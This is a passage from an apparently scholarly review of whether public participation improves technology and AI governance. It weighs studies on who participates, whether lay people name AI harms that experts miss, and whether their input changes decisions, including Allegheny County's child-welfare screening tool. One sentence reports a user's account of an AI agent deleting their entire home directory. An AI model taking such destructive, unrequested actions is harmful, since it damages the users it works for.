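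Law can also require consultation. In Oakland, California, the city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering a citizens' commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the commission has nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the city of failing to provide documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena treat the law as a partial exception to the pattern they describe and its troubles as the same pattern reappearing elsewhere, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against their theory.

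To find out whether participation changed a particular system, an investigator would compare the plans drawn up before participants arrived with the system that was deployed, and trace each difference to whoever asked for it. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a ledger that links contributions to changes, and changes to tests that others can rerun on later versions. The investigator would also need to count abandoned projects, because cancellation is the largest change participants can obtain and leaves no finished design to inspect.

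### Who turns up

Newig summarises research showing that influential and wealthy actors, such as large companies, and people with more extreme positions participate more than others. Birhane and colleagues write that the people left out are typically the very worst-off, who may read poorly, lack time or not belong to the right networks.

Organisers also bias who takes part. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined 37 AI projects and found that researchers usually recruited the participants and mostly chose end users or people who produce and label data. One project developed a tool for healthcare workers without involving patients. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, 32% of practitioners said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% had involved any. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%.

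In elite capture, locally powerful people take control of a participatory process and steer its benefits to themselves. Suppose a town lets a public meeting choose between two sites for a waste depot. Homeowners near the first site attend, but tenants near the second, many of whom work evenings, do not. The meeting unanimously chooses the second site, so the harm falls on people who were absent. Newig warns that when participants are very unequal, the process may suppress weaker interests more than a decision by the authority alone would.

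One reply is that the authority is not neutral either. Homeowners can lobby officials in private, where tenants may have less chance of being heard. Organisers can also hold meetings at other hours, pay people to come, or choose participants at random.

Random selection works poorly when the harm falls on a small group. If a technology would seriously hurt 2% of the population, a random panel of 15 has about a 74% chance (0.98¹⁵) of including none of them. Organisers can recruit likely victims instead, but only if they can identify them in advance.

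An unrepresentative group of participants does less damage when it only gives advice. A single tenant at a meeting can point out that lorries will pass a school, but cannot win a vote alone. Who participates therefore matters more when participants have more power, as critics of participation-washing want them to. To test whether participation shifts harm onto people who did not attend, researchers would have to measure harm among those people, both where participants made the decisions and where officials did. A trial of wells in Bangladesh made such a comparison possible by varying who decided.

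### Getting one's way

Some sceptics think that when people call a procedure fair and accept its result, they do so because they like the result. Most residents know little about how a council reached its decision, but they know whether they got what they wanted. Only those who lost have a reason to look for faults in the procedure, and complaining about the procedure sounds less selfish than complaining about losing. Judgements of fairness may therefore depend on the outcome, in which case the procedure itself can add little to public acceptance.

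An invented example shows how misleading a survey could then be. Of the 50 residents who get the decision they wanted, 80% call the procedure fair and 90% accept the decision. Of the 50 who do not, 20% call it fair and 30% accept the decision. Within each group, people who think the procedure fair are no more likely to accept the decision than people who think it unfair.

| View of the procedure | Winners | Losers | Share accepting the decision |
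| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair | 40 | 10 | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| Unfair | 10 | 40 | 21 of 50 (42%) |

A survey would find acceptance 36 percentage points higher among people who thought the procedure fair, although fairness had no effect on anyone.

In the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, a hearing made the procedure seem fairer even when it came too late to affect the decision. A better outcome cannot explain this, so the experiment counts against the extreme version of this argument. It does not answer the sceptics' main point, which is about acceptance. Newig expects a fair process to raise acceptance even among people who dislike the result, but concedes that in severe disputes over siting, fairness and compensation may both fail to win over the neighbours.

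Procedure can be useful even if the outcome matters more. People who lose out from a decision are the most likely to sue or protest, so even a small effect on them could decide whether a project goes ahead. And if participation brings the decision closer to what people want, the acceptance that follows is also a result of participation.

The two criticisms are also hard to reconcile. If procedure adds little to acceptance, a sham consultation should win few people over. Newig expects acceptance to stay low when participants think the decision has already been made. Participation-washing might still persuade judges, ministers and newspaper readers who did not take part.

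A direct test would randomly assign both who gets a voice and whose preferred decision wins, then compare the people who lost with a voice to those who lost without one. Several Swedish experiments have done this.

### What participation costs

Even if participation has all the effects its advocates expect, it still has to be worth the time and money. In *The dark side of coproduction*, Oliver, Kothari and Mays (2019) describe its drawbacks in health research, where researchers work with patients, clinicians or officials. Someone has to recruit people, arrange meetings, pay for travel and manage disagreements, all of which can delay the work. The strain can lead to burnout, and in their experience it often falls on junior or temporary staff, women and people of colour. They found very few evaluations that could show whether the benefits outweighed these drawbacks.

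Williams, Sarre and colleagues (2020), in *Lost in the shadows*, reply that most of this reflects bad practice and poor funding. Payments to patients are small compared with researchers' salaries, and many patients go unpaid because nobody budgeted for them. Disagreement can be a sign that different views are being heard. They are right that poor funding can be fixed, but proper pay would shift much of the burden from participants to organisers without removing it. Leaving people unpaid also favours those with more time and resources, as Mushkani notes in the ledger proposal.

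Delay matters most when the technology does a lot of good. Imagine a medical device that prevents 100 injuries a year and causes 20. If participation averts an extra 3% of the harm, as in the earlier invented example, it prevents 0.6 injuries a year. Introducing the device a month later would result in about 6.7 more injuries on balance, and participation would take 11 years to prevent that many. The delay would matter far less for shift-setting software that a hospital could easily do without for a month. Birhane and colleagues add that some benefits of participation, such as shared knowledge and a sense of empowerment, are real but hard to measure, so a calculation like this may undervalue it.

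When many organisations consult the same community, their requests also add up to a burden that no single organiser sees. Suppose six agencies each hold one evening meeting a month and want two people from the same neighbourhood group. If the group has four active members, each gives up three evenings a month. After years of campaigning in Detroit, Petty described herself as "beyond exhausted". Oliver and colleagues warn that people who feel ignored may refuse to take part again, so a pointless consultation can leave a later, more important one without the people it needs.

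## Whether participants name harms that developers and experts miss

Affected people can identify additional harms only if developers and experts miss some. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared three lists of AI harms to find out what developers and experts miss. The first was drawn from about 461,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's purpose and limits, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The second was the MIT Risk Repository, which contains 967 risks from 43 research and industry frameworks. The third was the AI Incident Database, which held 869 cases from media reports in which AI systems caused harm or failed.

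| Category | Recorded incidents | Researchers' risks | Developers' risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | under 2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | 0.6% |

The developers concentrated on two other categories, system failures and discriminatory or toxic output, which made up 81% of the risks they mentioned but only 51% of incidents. The category they most overlooked was malicious use, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Rao and colleagues suggest that experts underrate such harms because the harms depend on how people choose to behave, which is hard to predict.

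These figures are shares of a list, so a small share does not prove that a group overlooked a harm. If researchers write more about inequality, their share for fraud falls even if they write just as much about fraud. The developers' figures also count copied text, and 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others, so a few popular passages strongly affect the figures. The incident list is also biased, because journalists are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a slow rise in inequality. This may be why researchers seem to worry too much about inequality.

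Perhaps the more striking result is that only about 2% of the cards contained any substantive information about risk. Many cards describe slightly altered copies of other people's models, but even so, people other than the developers could add a lot.

Rao and colleagues had no list of harms from users or affected communities to compare, a gap they acknowledge. Their results therefore show which harms insiders under-report, but not whether affected people would report them. The first evidence on that question is discouraging.

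### What people think of first

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. Each participant read about one everyday use of a fictional chatbot called Waso. About half saw only the use, such as a journalist getting help with writing, and had to describe something that could go wrong. The researchers built the scenarios around 12 kinds of failure, including malicious use and improper collection of data, and eight AI experts checked that the scenarios fitted those failures.

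Participants mostly thought of the chatbot giving bad answers. About 28% of responses mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output, and 27% mentioned invented facts. Few mentioned how developers obtain their data, and few mentioned malicious use, although the journalist scenario, for example, was meant to suggest a colleague using the chatbot to fabricate news. The participants thus had the same large blind spot as the developers on Hugging Face. In the detection formula given earlier, their chance of noticing malicious use may be hardly better than a developer's, in which case adding more participants would help little.

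The survey probably exaggerates how much participants miss. It asked for one thing that could go wrong, so a participant who thought of three would normally have written down the most obvious. Most scenarios also cast the participant as the chatbot's user, and people may be slow to imagine themselves causing harm, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In addition, 93% of the sample already used generative AI. The few non-users mentioned improper data collection more often, and one called the technology "built on the theft of intellectual properties". Users of a tool and people whose work went into it without their consent have different reasons to look for faults, so there is a case for recruiting both.

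The other half of the sample read the same scenarios with the failure included and rated how likely it was. They tended to rate failures that arise from how people use the technology as most likely. Everyone who read about classmates getting Waso to write their essays thought it very likely. People can evidently recognise some dangers they would not have volunteered. If an organiser asks an open question and nobody mentions fraud, the participants may still consider fraud likely.

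### Prompting people to think more widely

If people recognise more harms than they volunteer, a good prompt might bring out the rest. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* with 45 people, mostly students or professionals in technical fields. After a short tutorial, each participant had to describe at least two good and two bad uses of an AI system. The systems included an app that infers mood from facial video and a device that listens continuously to older people with dementia.

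The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of 15. One group went straight to the task. Another first read two AI-written stories about the system, one ending well and one badly. The third group discussed such stories with chatbots playing a moderator and experts, such as a doctor or an engineer. The researchers then sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types and measured how evenly they were spread, using a quantity called Shannon entropy:

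H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of harms belonging to type i. If every harm is of one type, H is 0. If the harms are spread evenly over eight types, H is 3, because 2³ = 8. More generally, 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common types that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture than H itself.

| Group | Harms named | Types covered (of 17) | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common types |
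| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No stories | 62 | 7 | 2.33 | 5.0 |
| Stories | 69 | 10 | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| Stories and discussion | 68 | 17 | 3.70 | 13.0 |

The variety of harms named increased greatly. Without stories, 79% of the harms were damage to health or well-being, loss of a service, or loss of privacy. Only the discussion group named cultural harms, economic losses or technology-facilitated violence. The number of harms hardly changed, perhaps because the task asked everyone for the same minimum.

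Zhao and colleagues report that all the differences in entropy are statistically significant, but their test statistics are implausibly large for 45 people (one is −686). They seem to have treated thousands of computer-generated resamples as independent evidence. The two people who sorted the harms into types also agreed only moderately with each other. With 15 people per group, the direction of the effect is more credible than its exact size.

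A bigger problem for the claim about affected people is that the extra variety may have come from the stories themselves. They were designed to raise ethical problems, and some described an AI system misjudging a patient because of diet, occupation or culture. Participants who named cultural harms may have worked them out for themselves or remembered them from the stories. Sceptics have the same suspicion about briefings, and the experiment gives it some support, since different materials produced different lists.

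Zhao and colleagues repeated the study with 150 participants simulated by a language model and again found more varied answers with stories (entropy of 1.84, 2.21 and 3.16), which they regard as supporting evidence. But simulated participants have never been ill or looked after a relative with dementia. If the materials alone can make their answers more varied, then a similar effect in real people isn't evidence that they drew on experience. A developer could presumably get much of the same benefit by reading the stories.

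A prompt can also narrow what people contribute. In *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025), 251 students at two European universities, most of them studying computer science or related subjects, attended an hour's lecture on AI bias and harm. Each then judged two short scenarios in which biased diagnostic or hiring software affected someone, choosing up to two harms from a fixed list. When the scenario involved a poorly fitted diagnostic model, 80% of responses included harm to the patient's health or well-being. When developers had tested hiring software on unrepresentative data, 72% included lost opportunities for applicants.

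These answers are sensible, but participants choosing from a list cannot name a harm that its compilers missed. The method is better suited to testing whether people connect particular types of bias with particular harms. There was strong evidence that the choice of harms varied with the type of bias in only one of eight combinations of setting and affected party, which concerned harms to groups of patients, such as stereotyping. Tantalaki and colleagues also pooled the students' answers with ChatGPT's, and note that some students chose technology-facilitated violence where the scenario contained none. They recommend repeating the study with people who hold the roles described.

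### People with experience of the harm

*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original claim, because its participants belonged to the community whose harms they discussed. Sixteen queer people at an AI conference formed four groups, and each group spent 30 minutes on one kind of system: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot funded by personalised advertising, software that removes sexually explicit images, or the work of labelling hateful content to train such software. The groups used a worksheet that covered each stage of development and four categories of harm.

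Some of the points participants raised were very specific. The group discussing labelling pointed out that queer workers in countries where homosexuality is a crime cannot explain why the material distresses them, or seek legal help, without risking prosecution. The group discussing the therapy chatbot worried that training it on transcripts of past therapy would lead it to treat queerness as an illness. It also said the chatbot may be safer for a young person in a hostile home than seeing a therapist. A general assessment of the chatbot could easily miss both the danger and the benefit.

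However, Pranav and colleagues did not ask anyone else to examine the same systems, and they acknowledge that they cannot show that a technical audit would have missed these harms, only that the harms match patterns in published research. That match makes the harms more credible but less new, since a developer who had read the research could have named many of them. The participants also worked in AI-related fields, so it is unclear how much they drew on their experience as queer people and how much on their professional knowledge.

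All four groups traced the harms back to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. If that is right, consulting people when a prototype is ready would be too late to remove the cause. But the worksheet included direct questions about those stages, and Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that it may have steered the groups towards similar conclusions. The systems were also of kinds already in use, so participants could draw on years of experience with content moderation. People judging a wholly new technology would lack such experience.

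### Citizens looking further ahead

Researchers in technology assessment have tried the harder task of asking people about technologies that barely exist. In March 2008 researchers at Arizona State University and North Carolina State University held the National Citizens' Technology Forum, an American adaptation of the Danish consensus conference. Seventy-four people at six sites across the country considered how nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and brain science might one day be combined to enhance human abilities. The panel at each site met in person at the beginning and end of the month. In between, the panels met online to talk with one another and question experts.

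The panels worried that existing regulation would be inadequate and that only the rich could afford enhancement. They generally wanted treating the sick to take priority over enhancing the healthy. These are reasonable concerns, and ordinary people reached them after a month of part-time study. But the panels had read briefing material and heard from specialists, and bioethicists had been discussing unequal access to enhancement for years. The panels seem to have named few, if any, harms that experts had not.

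The organisers had a different standard, by which a panel does well if it considers a wide range of plausible futures and leaves people better prepared for whichever one happens. A panel can meet that standard even if some of the futures it discussed never happen. One organiser, David Guston, is a leading advocate of anticipatory governance, which Tantalaki and colleagues describe as encouraging people to explore plausible impacts early instead of predicting consequences with certainty.

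That is a fair defence of holding the forum, since nobody could have forecast the next 20 years of brain implants in a month of meetings. But it undercuts much of the claim that participants detect harms early. Discussing a plausible harm that never occurs may have been useful for the panel, but a developer who redesigned a product to avoid it would have wasted the effort. If a panel's warnings cannot be judged wrong, its record gives developers no reason to act on one warning more than another.

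Researchers could compare old panels' warnings with what later happened, but published comparisons of this kind are hard to find. One reason is that a warning can be too vague to check. The 2008 forum's warning that regulation may be inadequate does not specify which product will hurt whom, or by when, so almost any later scandal could confirm it. A warning that a particular implant will stop working when its maker goes bankrupt would be far easier to check. Researchers could adapt Rao and colleagues' method by sorting a panel's warnings and later incidents into the same categories, preferably along with a list that experts drew up at the same time as the panel. To make such comparisons possible, organisers would have to ask panels for more specific warnings than they usually do.

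### Earlier than what?

Whether participation reveals harms earlier depends on what it is compared with. Often the realistic alternative is to release the technology and listen to complaints. Schemes for tracking problems after release have grown quickly. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) write in *Move Fast and Mend Things* that the AI Incident Database holds over 1,600 reports and that a similar OECD monitor, which draws on news coverage, lists over 17,000 incidents.

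Rowe and colleagues used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and kept about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI or serious anxiety about it. The model then grouped the harms into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without starting from an existing list. In a check of 50 of the kept posts, about 70% were about AI harm, so the full collection contains many irrelevant posts. The largest category, covering 45% of posts, was user frustration, much of it routine complaints about a product.

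Two researchers compared the Reddit list, which has 47 headings, with the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository's classification. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of them, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including the concentration of power. It also included harms missing from the experts' classification, such as unpredictable pay set by algorithms for delivery drivers, extra work caused by employers adopting AI too soon, and grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion. This is the most direct evidence here that ordinary people name harms absent from an expert list. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, because a longer list will nearly always contain details that a shorter one does not. An expert asked about gig workers' pay might well have recognised the problem.

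Few people in the survey by Li and colleagues thought of problems with data, but about 74,000 of the posts in the Reddit study concerned privacy. Many of these were complaints that companies were training models on people's data without permission. People who say little about a harm when asked for one example may still write about it at length when it bothers them.

Participants could probably have named some of these harms before release. Delivery drivers know how much an unpredictable wage disrupts a household, and could have said so on seeing a description of the pay system. Grief over an AI companion would have been harder to predict, because people feel it only after they have become attached to one. Posts about AI agents acting out of control rose steeply in early 2026, when companies released tools that could take actions on a user's computer. One user found that an agent had deleted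 their entire home directory. Engineers had foreseen that sort of accident in general terms, and a panel of future users might not have been more precise.

Complaints can also reveal patterns that no participant could see alone. The loan applicant in the earlier example sees only one refusal. Suppose the lender runs a reporting scheme and receives 40 complaints of unfair refusal, 20 of them from a minority that makes up 20% of applicants. If all applicants were equally likely to complain, the minority would account for about 8, and the chance of 20 or more would be below 1 in 10,000. The lender would have good reason to examine the software, though it would still have to rule out that members of the minority complain more readily.

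The drawback of relying on complaints after release is that somebody has to be hurt first. How much this matters depends on how fast a technology spreads and how fast its makers respond. Suppose a service gains 10,000 users a month and injures one user in 1,000 each month. It will injure 780 people in its first year, or 10 if complaints lead to a complete fix after one month. Prompt reporting would then prevent almost 99% of the first year's injuries, leaving about 1% that early participation could prevent.

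Few real cases are this favourable. Complaints help much less when the damage appears only after decades, when the first victims die, or when a company has built so much on a design that it cannot change it within a month. Some affected people are also unlikely to complain online. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and a person with dementia is unlikely to post about the device listening to them. Rowe and colleagues claim that their method shortens the time it takes to detect harms, but their comparison with the MIT classification concerns which harms people named, not when. Testing the claim would require the date on which each harm first appeared in a workshop, an online complaint and an expert report.

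### More harms, more varied harms and more true harms

Participants can improve on a developer's list of harms by adding more harms, new kinds of harm, or harms that are likely to happen. The studies differ in which of these they measured.

| Study | Number of harms | Variety of harms | Whether the harms were true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rao and colleagues | Counted, but lists not comparable in length | Compared between developers, researchers and incidents | Compared with incidents by category, not harm by harm |
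| Li and colleagues | One answer requested per person | Recorded which kinds people named | Not checked |
| Zhao and colleagues | Almost the same in all groups | Much greater with stories and discussion | Not checked |
| Tantalaki and colleagues | Limited to two choices per question | Limited to a fixed list | Not checked |
| Pranav and colleagues | No comparison group | No comparison group | Consistent with earlier research |
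| Rowe and colleagues | Very large, with no group before release | Compared with an expert classification | Reports of experiences and fears, not individually verified |

Adding to a list of possible harms can reduce injuries only if the additions include harms that would really occur, and a longer or more varied list does not guarantee that. In an invented example, a developer lists 10 harms, of which 9 would occur, and participants add 20 more, of which 2 would occur. The list is now three times as long and probably much more varied, but it contains only two more true harms. If those two are deaths, the exercise was well worth holding. But the developer also has 18 more false alarms to investigate. If the developer has time to look into only 10 of the 30 and cannot tell which are true, it would deal with fewer than 4 true harms on average, compared with 9 before.

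Variety in the harms people list is still useful evidence when the concern is that everyone on a team thinks alike. A list confined to privacy and inaccurate output has almost certainly left something out, and Zhao and colleagues show that people can be led to consider other harms in less than an hour. They do not show that these additional harms deserve as much attention as the original ones.

Checking whether participants' warnings are correct is harder than counting them, partly because when a warning is heeded, no one can observe whether the harm would have occurred. The measures that Cumbrian farmers and others rejected in 1997 are an example.

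## Whether what participants say changes the technology

A warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, but few projects keep the records needed to trace a change to the person who asked for it. Most studies therefore rely on a panel's recommendations, a later decision, and the recollections of people involved.

### How researchers have looked for influence

Early studies of participatory technology assessment (pTA) looked for its effects on the state. *Stop looking up the ladder* (Loeber, Griessler and Versteeg, 2011) describes these studies as treating the state as a self-contained decision-maker. Later studies also looked for effects elsewhere, because a panel might influence a research programme or a public debate without changing any law.

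TAMI, a two-year project funded by the European Commission, brought together a dozen organisations, including the Danish Board of Technology and the Rathenau Institute, to work out how to judge technology assessment. In their results, published by the Europäische Akademie (2004), they distinguish between raising knowledge, forming attitudes and opinions, and initiating action. Only initiating action could count as uptake, because a panel might teach politicians a great deal and change many minds without changing the technology.

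The broad definition has a good reason behind it, since clients usually order an assessment without promising to act on it, and assessors can only try to produce results that are hard to ignore. But the TAMI members also acknowledge that public funding raises the question of whether assessment is worth the money. Institutes facing that question benefit from a definition under which almost any exercise has some impact.

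Loeber, Griessler and Versteeg think that both kinds of study miss how an exercise affects the relationships between different political arenas. They examined three debates as processes, two on xenotransplantation (transplanting animal organs into people) in the Netherlands and Switzerland, and one on genetic testing in Austria. The Swiss organisers ran their panel of 28 citizens jointly with a ministry and the national science foundation to connect it to official policymaking. Tracing a debate over time can reveal indirect influence, such as an opposition party using a panel's argument two years later. But many other things happen in two years, which makes it harder to tell what the panel contributed.

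*If deliberation is the answer, what is the question?* (2022) reviews the aims of public engagement in science and technology and asks whether engagement achieves them. It finds some ad hoc evidence of progress but no robust evaluation. A few empirical studies examined individual exercises, but none used rigorous systematic review methods or a high-quality evaluation plan registered in advance. The review argues that advocates of engagement should have to produce robust evidence that it achieves its aims, because it costs money and can delay research, and disadvantaged people may bear much of the burden.

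It also suggests why the evidence is missing. Organisers have an incentive to promise a lot beforehand and keep their goals vague, so they can call any result a success. Because policymaking is messy, they also have an excuse when nobody can find an effect.

Engagement may influence decisions despite the lack of good evaluations. The review also leaves out protests and campaigns, because it covers only exercises that researchers or decision-makers initiate. But after decades of public engagement, the people who organise it still rely mostly on individual cases to show that it changes decisions.

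### When the decision matches the advice

Denmark's first consensus conference, held in 1987 on gene technology in industry and agriculture, is often cited as a success. Parliament afterwards excluded genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme. If the panel caused this, its effect was considerable, because the state declined to fund a line of research. But Denmark had already passed a law restricting gene technology in 1986, so many politicians may have needed little persuading.

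An American case has a clearer sequence of events. In 2014 NASA was choosing between two versions of its Asteroid Redirect Mission. A spacecraft would either capture a small asteroid whole or pick up a boulder from a larger one, then bring the rock into orbit around the moon for astronauts to study. NASA commissioned a public forum from ECAST, a network that included Arizona State University and the Museum of Science in Boston. CSPO's *A Participatory Technology Assessment of NASA's Asteroid Initiative* describes the plan for one-day discussions in Boston and Phoenix, with participants chosen to reflect each region's diversity, and a six-week online forum.

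Participants also discussed how to detect dangerous asteroids, how to protect the Earth from them, and how to get to Mars. For Mars, they preferred to send people into orbit first, along with robots. For the asteroid mission, they favoured the boulder option by a wide margin. According to ASU News' *ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015), NASA managers saw the preliminary results before deciding, and the agency chose the boulder option in early 2015.

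NASA Watch, a website critical of the agency, ran the headline *NASA Pays for Decision Making Advice on a Decision It Already Made*. The full report by ECAST (2015) appeared only in September, months after NASA had announced its choice. If managers saw the preliminary results before they decided, the headline is wrong about the order of events, but the forum may still have made no difference.

With only two options, agreement proves little. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the forum will determine NASA's choice. If it does not, NASA is equally likely to choose either option. After learning that NASA chose the participants' favourite, the observer should raise the 20% to

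0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33,

or 33%. If NASA's engineers were already 80% likely to choose the boulder for their own reasons, the figure rises only to 24%. A note of what each manager preferred before seeing the results would be much better evidence than the match itself.

NASA was also unusually receptive. *How Would You Defend the Planet* (Farooque and Kessler, 2023) recounts that the agency's request for ideas seemed to have been written with ECAST in mind. An organisation that seeks public advice is more likely than most to use it. Participants were also choosing between two missions, neither of which threatened them in particular, so the case offers little evidence of whether an agency would accept an unwelcome warning. NASA cancelled the mission in 2017.

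### What 300 environmental decisions show

A larger sample can show whether decisions tend to differ when participants have more influence. Jens Newig's research group at Leuphana University in Germany has assembled the largest sample from published case studies of environmental decisions, such as management plans and permits. Few of these decisions concern new technologies, but they raise the same question of whether an authority acts on what people tell it.

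Newig, Jager and colleagues (2019) describe their method in *Learning in participatory environmental governance*. They found more than 2,000 cases in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and randomly selected 307 of the 639 that had enough detail. Three trained readers separately scored each case on 259 variables, mostly from 0 to 4. The researchers then averaged the scores, giving more weight to those the readers were more confident in.

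They judged power delegation from the design of each process and scored the decision itself from −4 to 4. A score of 0 meant the environment would fare the same as under business as usual, 4 was close to the best achievable result, and −4 was close to the worst.

Three further scores measured learning: how far participants reasoned with one another (deliberation), how far they and others gained knowledge and skills (capacity building), and how far local knowledge and new ideas entered the decision. Deliberation averaged 1.74 out of 4 and capacity building 1.69. The third score, a fairly direct measure of uptake, averaged only 1.09, so participants and officials evidently learned more from each other than they put into the final text.

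More knowledge and ideas went into the decision where participants had more power and where organisers used structured methods, such as professional facilitation and set procedures for collecting and combining what people knew. After allowing for these factors, the researchers found that less went into the decision where communication was more intensive. The data cannot show why, but the researchers suggest that people may have voiced opinions and concerns without discussing them further.

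Newig and colleagues then used regression to see which factors predicted a stronger environmental decision. The table shows standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.21 means that when a factor is one standard deviation higher and the other factors stay the same, the environmental score is 0.21 standard deviations higher on average. In a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a decision from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

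| Factor | Process and context | Learning only | All factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power delegation | 0.21* | | 0.18* |
| Trust | 0.20* | | 0.17* |
| Cooperative attitudes | 0.19* | | 0.16* |
| Intensity of communication | 0.07 | | 0.07 |
| Deliberation | | 0.29* | 0.04 |
| Capacity building | | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Knowledge and ideas in the decision | | 0.16* | 0.09 |
| Share of variation explained | 34% | 25% | 35% |

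An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The first and third models also included other factors, such as the diversity of participants, none of which was significant.

Learning seems to matter only when the model leaves out power, trust and cooperation. When they are included, the learning coefficients shrink and are no longer significant, and learning explains only one additional percentage point of the variation. The coefficient for power delegation hardly changes.

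This counts against the substantive argument. If participation improved decisions mainly by adding local knowledge, the decisions that drew on more of it should have been clearly better for the environment. It seems more likely that participants with power got stronger protections because they wanted them.

The result does not refute the argument, though. The score for knowledge and ideas combined two measures that were only weakly correlated (0.29), and a rough measure tends to hide a real effect. Local knowledge can also improve a decision in ways that this environmental score would miss, for instance by sparing farmers a useless restriction. Using the same database but another statistical method, Jager, Newig and colleagues (2020) found in *Pathways to Implementation* that participation did have part of its effect by building capacity, and part by bringing stakeholders' views closer together.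 The finding about power is therefore more dependable than the finding about learning.

Even the link between delegating power to participants and stronger environmental decisions could reflect the authority's own goals. An authority that wants to save a wetland, for example, might invite conservationists to write the plan but would have adopted a strict one without them. Jager, Challies and colleagues tested this in *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?* by accounting for the authority's environmental goals. Most of the links between participation and stronger decisions largely disappeared, but the link with power delegation remained.

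The group's fuller analysis, published in 2023, covered 305 cases in 22 Western democracies, and its results were more favourable to participation. Communication, power delegation and the representation of different groups all affected the strength of environmental provisions, even after the researchers accounted for the authority's goals. Power delegation was the most stable predictor across the tests. More intensive communication predicted stronger provisions for conservation but not for environmental health, which is closer to the harms that concern people affected by a technology.

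The 2023 analysis also found that participants' own environmental views strongly predicted the result. Jager and colleagues had earlier found that decisions were weaker where groups with an interest in exploiting a resource were better represented. Giving participants power therefore seems to move a decision towards what they want. As with elite capture, uptake could then be high while people who took no part ended up worse off.

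These studies have two other limitations. Researchers do not choose at random which environmental decisions to write up, so the published cases may be unusual. The scores also describe the text of a decision, which an authority might not adopt or carry out. Challies, Newig and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied whether the results of participation inform policy and are put into practice.

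### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. When someone calls the child-welfare hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, the tool gives the family a risk score based on data the county already holds. A call screener considers the score when deciding whether to send an investigator. The county's Department of Human Services consulted outsiders, commissioned an ethical review and published its evaluations, so the case is unusually well documented.

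| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2014 | The county invites bids for the tool |
| August 2016 | Call screeners start using Version 1 |
| April 2017 | The county publishes an ethical review and its response |
| January 2018 | Consultants evaluate how the county introduced the tool |
| December 2018 | Version 2 replaces Version 1 |
| April 2019 | The county publishes an evaluation of the tool's effects |
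| September 2023 | The county summarises a second evaluation of effects |
| October 2026 | Pandey and Saxena publish their critique |

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, lists community engagement, ethical review and independent evaluation among the steps that preceded deployment. But the published evaluations date from 2018 or later, so they could influence only later versions of the tool.

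The county says it held six meetings about the project, three of them early on to gather feedback from "key external stakeholders". Pandey and Saxena identified these stakeholders from the 2018 evaluation, which lists the department's own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose data the tool uses do not appear as participants in any of the documents Pandey and Saxena read.

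Scott Hollander, who ran KidsVoice, an organisation that represents children in the child-welfare system, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that he had attended several of the meetings and thought officials took the comments seriously. This is good evidence that officials listened to those who attended. But an advocate for children may not share the concerns of a parent who fears losing custody, and neither his account nor the county's identifies a comment that changed the tool.

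In a later, separate study by Brown and colleagues (2019), cited by Pandey and Saxena, affected families objected that the tool treats poverty as a sign that something is wrong with a family. Poor families use public services more, so a county tends to hold more data about them. A family could therefore get a higher score partly because it had asked for help. Pandey and Saxena found no official document showing that the county had considered this objection for the design, even to reject it.

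The recorded discussion at the community meetings was narrower. People asked whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, and presenters replied that it would use only data the county already had. That answer would reassure someone worried about new data collection, but it does not address a parent's objection to how the county uses the data it already has.

The ethical review did not take up the families' objection either. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who wrote it, reasoned that it is hard to object on ethical grounds to using the most accurate predictor available. Pandey and Saxena reply that this turns a political question, whether the county should treat poverty as a risk, into a technical one about whether poverty predicts risk. They have a point, since most people would want to discuss whether an insurer should use customers' ethnicity to predict accidents, even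 if it might make the predictions more accurate.

The official record did include some basic criticism, so Pandey and Saxena go too far in suggesting that it had no place there. The contents page of Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) lists questions about whether the tool uses race or earlier allegations, and whether it merely predicts the child-welfare system's own decisions, which is a serious challenge to its purpose. Someone had evidently raised these points, and the county thought it had to answer them.

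The most clearly documented change is Version 2, which updated the algorithm, the data sources and the related policies. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) attributes this update to the findings of the impact evaluation and a commitment to continuous improvement. The report mentions community feedback only as part of the process before Version 1. The published record does not connect any feature of the tool to something a family said, though the county may have made other changes in response to the meetings without recording them.

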